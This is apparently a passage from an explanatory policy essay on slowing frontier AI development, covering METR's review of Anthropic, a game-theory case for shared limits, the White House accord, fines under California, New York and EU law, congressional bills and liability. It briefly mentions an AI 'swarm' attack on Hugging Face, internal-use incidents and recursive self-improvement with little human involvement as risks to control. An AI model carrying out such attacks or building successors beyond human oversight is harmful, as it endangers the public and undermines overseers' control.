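A separate METR project gives some idea of what outside evaluators can learn with deep access. From mid-August to late October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to measure how fast the company was improving its models. It estimated that the pace had roughly doubled compared with the period before October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

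METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Without METR, readers would have had only the company's account. METR's report may also have encouraged Anthropic to tell investors five days later that it had met its own threshold for automated research, although the company was already planning to publish an analysis.

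But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to develop AI faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible and both lead to the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell whether safety or profit mattered more. The public had to trust METR's conclusion about Anthropic, though this is better than having to trust Anthropic's own.

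### Why a shared limit costs less

More than 1,200 employees wanted companies to slow down together because a company that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage. Axios compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two developers are each considering whether to delay a model by two months. Delaying reduces a developer's own expected losses from accidents by $500 million. If both delay, each loses $300 million in sales. If only one does, it loses $2 billion in sales and the other gains $1.7 billion from customers who switch.

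| | Rival waits | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | Gains $0.2 billion | Loses $1.5 billion |
| Developer goes ahead | Gains $1.7 billion | No change |

Each developer does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, so both go ahead and gain nothing. If both waited, each would gain $200 million. A promise to wait would not be enough, because either could make another $1.5 billion by breaking it. A penalty of more than $1.5 billion for going ahead would solve the problem, as long as both developers were sure they would have to pay it.

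Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for such a limit on 22 November in an essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", beyond which further progress would depend on how well they understand their models' behaviour. He also published figures on OpenAI's pretraining progress. Freedom Bunker reports that Sam Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published for some time.

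Pachocki's proposal is easier to agree on early, while no company knows whether it will reach the limit first. A company about to cross the limit would have a strong reason to argue for a higher one. The figures also help, because each company needs to see how close the others are to the limit. No binding agreement existed by late November.

Amodei prefers legislation. Amodei lists five principles for a federal law:

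- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would have to test the models and submit to audits.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement.
- The law would pace the frontier as a whole, for example through the 60- to 90-day waits he has proposed.

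The first three principles mostly make it harder to hide a risk. The other two reduce the penalty for waiting and are the hardest to write. Mowshowitz supports required risk assessments but doubts that anyone can word the requirement so that a reluctant company couldn't game it. He points out that Anthropic already has a compliance document for Senate Bill 53 alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

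### The White House accord

The companies have already made a weak joint promise. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump wants the government to use for AI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder were at the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

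In the safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed, each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent evaluator or auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight. The accord creates no legal requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

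The accord could still help with companies that had little outside scrutiny before, and it may set a pattern for later laws. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the text acknowledges it might make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations over time. But the accord does not limit how much risk a company may take or how fast it may go. In the example above, both developers could sign it and still go ahead.

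In May the US government also announced agreements that let it evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). Officials had renegotiated partnerships that began under President Biden.

### Antitrust law

Two rivals that privately agreed to delay their products could be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the association argued that lower prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

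Companies can usually share research on safeguards or agree on how to test a model without much antitrust risk, because this doesn't directly restrict what they sell. Agreeing on release dates or the speed of research is much riskier. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and wants the US government to grant an antitrust waiver. A law that required every company to wait equally long would avoid most of the problem, because the companies wouldn't need to make an agreement with each other.

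Antitrust law is also a convenient excuse for inaction, because it does not stop any company from slowing down alone, telling the public what it has done, or asking Congress for rules that bind its competitors.

### Objections to a common limit

The most common objection to slowing down is that Chinese developers would catch up. When Trump signed the accord, he said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as supporters of Amodei's call to slow down, and Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as opponents. Huang also has a commercial interest, because a slower industry might buy fewer of Nvidia's chips.

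If Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, American companies could wait two or three months and still be ahead, though repeated waits could use up the lead. Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to chips and to seek an agreement with its government. He thinks a speed limit on recursive self-improvement is just about possible, and compares it to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet missiles. Inspectors would find it much harder to tell what a data centre was computing than to count missile launchers from satellites. The American and Chinese governments have taken a smaller step by agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

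Another objection is that large companies want rules because they can afford them and smaller rivals can't. The investor Jason Calacanis asked whether Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to suit itself. The risk depends on the type of rule. Licences and audits cost a small company proportionally more, so California limits its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A limit on the pace of frontier development mostly restrains the leaders and lets others catch up, but it would benefit the leaders if it kept every company in its current position.

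Some people also doubt that the government would use its power well, and recent events give them reason to. In the two months before the staff letter, the Trump administration restricted frontier models with few clear rules and little transparency, Nolan reports. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. These episodes show that a government can stop a launch quickly. Companies might therefore want a law that defines when it may do so, and that courts can enforce against the government as well as against companies.

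### What the law requires now

California, New York and the European Union have each passed laws on frontier models. These laws generally require companies to describe their risks and protections, and punish companies that fail to do so or that break their own rules.

| Law | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
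| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| The EU's AI Act, with duties since August 2025 and fines since August 2026 | Test the most capable models; assess and reduce their serious risks; report serious incidents; protect the models from theft | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

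California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries matter because the worst known incident happened inside a company. A developer may still choose the level of risk it accepts in its framework, and may weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. New York's legislature originally passed maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, but the final version cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

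The European Commission can fine a company, order it to reduce a risk, restrict the sale of its model in the EU, or have the model withdrawn. Even so, a developer that follows the Code of Practice largely sets its own limit on acceptable risk.

### A fine compared with an earlier launch

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which the company takes in every eight minutes at that rate.

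Suppose that breaking a rule let Anthropic launch a model six weeks early, and that the model raised its revenue by 5% during that time. The company would take in an extra

42 × $183 million × 0.05 = about $384 million

If it kept a fifth of this after paying for computing and other costs, it would gain about $77 million, or 77 times the $1 million fine. Launching just one day early would add about $9 million in revenue and $1.8 million in profit, which is still more than the fine.

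The EU's fine could be much larger. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matched its third-quarter revenue, its revenue for 2026 would be about $50 billion, and a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion. That is many times the gain from the early launch. It is also about the penalty needed to make both developers wait in the earlier example, but only if they were certain to pay it. If regulators caught and fined one offender in five, the expected penalty would be $300 million.

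A fine set as a percentage of revenue also keeps up with a growing company better than a fixed sum does. In October 2025, a few weeks after Senate Bill 53 became law, Anthropic was projecting annualised revenue of $20 billion to $26 billion for 2026, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. By the third quarter, its annualised revenue was $67 billion, so the California fine was more than 60% smaller as a share of revenue than it would have been under that projection. The European fine also lags behind growth, because the Commission bases it on the previous year's revenue, but it catches up.

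This comparison understates the force of the American laws. A company can commit several violations, and an investigation takes up executives' time and exposes internal documents. Customers and investors read about it, and people who suffer harm can use a broken promise as evidence in their own lawsuits. For a company that has just sold shares to the public, these costs could easily exceed $77 million. They come mostly from publicity, and the fine itself would hardly matter.

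### Proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which has become law. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
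| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | The government must approve an advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against other people; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

A power to block models would change a company's decision far more than a $1 million fine would. A developer that expected the regulator to reject a poorly protected model would gain nothing by rushing to finish it. Under the MONITOR Act, nobody could release such a model until the regulator acted, whereas a launch at OpenAI or Anthropic usually goes ahead if the board does nothing. But a slow or cautious regulator would also delay useful and fairly safe models, and requiring approval before release would do little about internal deployment.

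The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's five principles because it covers evaluators and the pace of development. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, which is a long time when developers release several models a year.

All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. In 2025 the industry had pushed for federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state ones. Amodei opposes preemption for most safety rules and wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in thezvi).

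### What lawsuits can and cannot do

Liability can make a company pay for harm to others without a regulator having to work out in advance which protections the company needs. In the earlier example of a model theft, a developer that chose to count a tenth of the harm to others as its own loss spent more than four times as much on protection as one that ignored that harm. A purely selfish developer would spend the larger amount too if it expected lawsuits to make it pay for a tenth of the harm.

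People who sue a developer over an attack may struggle to prove which model the attacker used, or that the attack would have failed without it. Under ordinary negligence law, they must also show that the developer did not take reasonable care, which is hard to define when the technology is new. Amodei wants to keep this system, with companies responsible "when they fail to exercise reasonable care", and does not want compliance with AI laws to protect them from lawsuits. A stricter rule would make a developer pay damages even if it had been careful. Victims would not have to prove a lack of care, and the developer would have a reason to look for protections that nobody else had thought of.

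Under any liability rule, a company can pay no more than it has. Anthropic's $131 billion in cash and short-term investments would cover only about 13% of a $1 trillion disaster, even if it owed nothing to anyone else. Its shareholders have more at stake, since their shares were worth roughly $1.4 trillion at the end of November and bankruptcy could make them worthless. That gives them a strong reason to be careful, but no stronger for a $20 trillion disaster than for a $2 trillion one.

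The problem is worse for smaller companies. In the theft example, a startup worth $5 billion would spend only about $124 million on protection, compared with $216 million for a developer with $10 billion to lose. That spending would leave a 4.5% risk of theft, however much damage the theft could do. Lawmakers could require such a company to carry insurance, which would give the insurer a reason to inspect its protections. But insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe, as Anthropic has warned its investors.

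Lawsuits also come after the harm. As a partial solution, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed awarding punitive damages for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. A company would then pay for the large risk it took, and would do so while it still had the money. The attack on Hugging Face would be an obvious case. It did little damage, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm could have done hundreds of billions of dollars' worth. American courts would probably have to allow larger awards first. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss, so a near miss that cost its victim $1 million would usually cost the developer less than $11 million in all.
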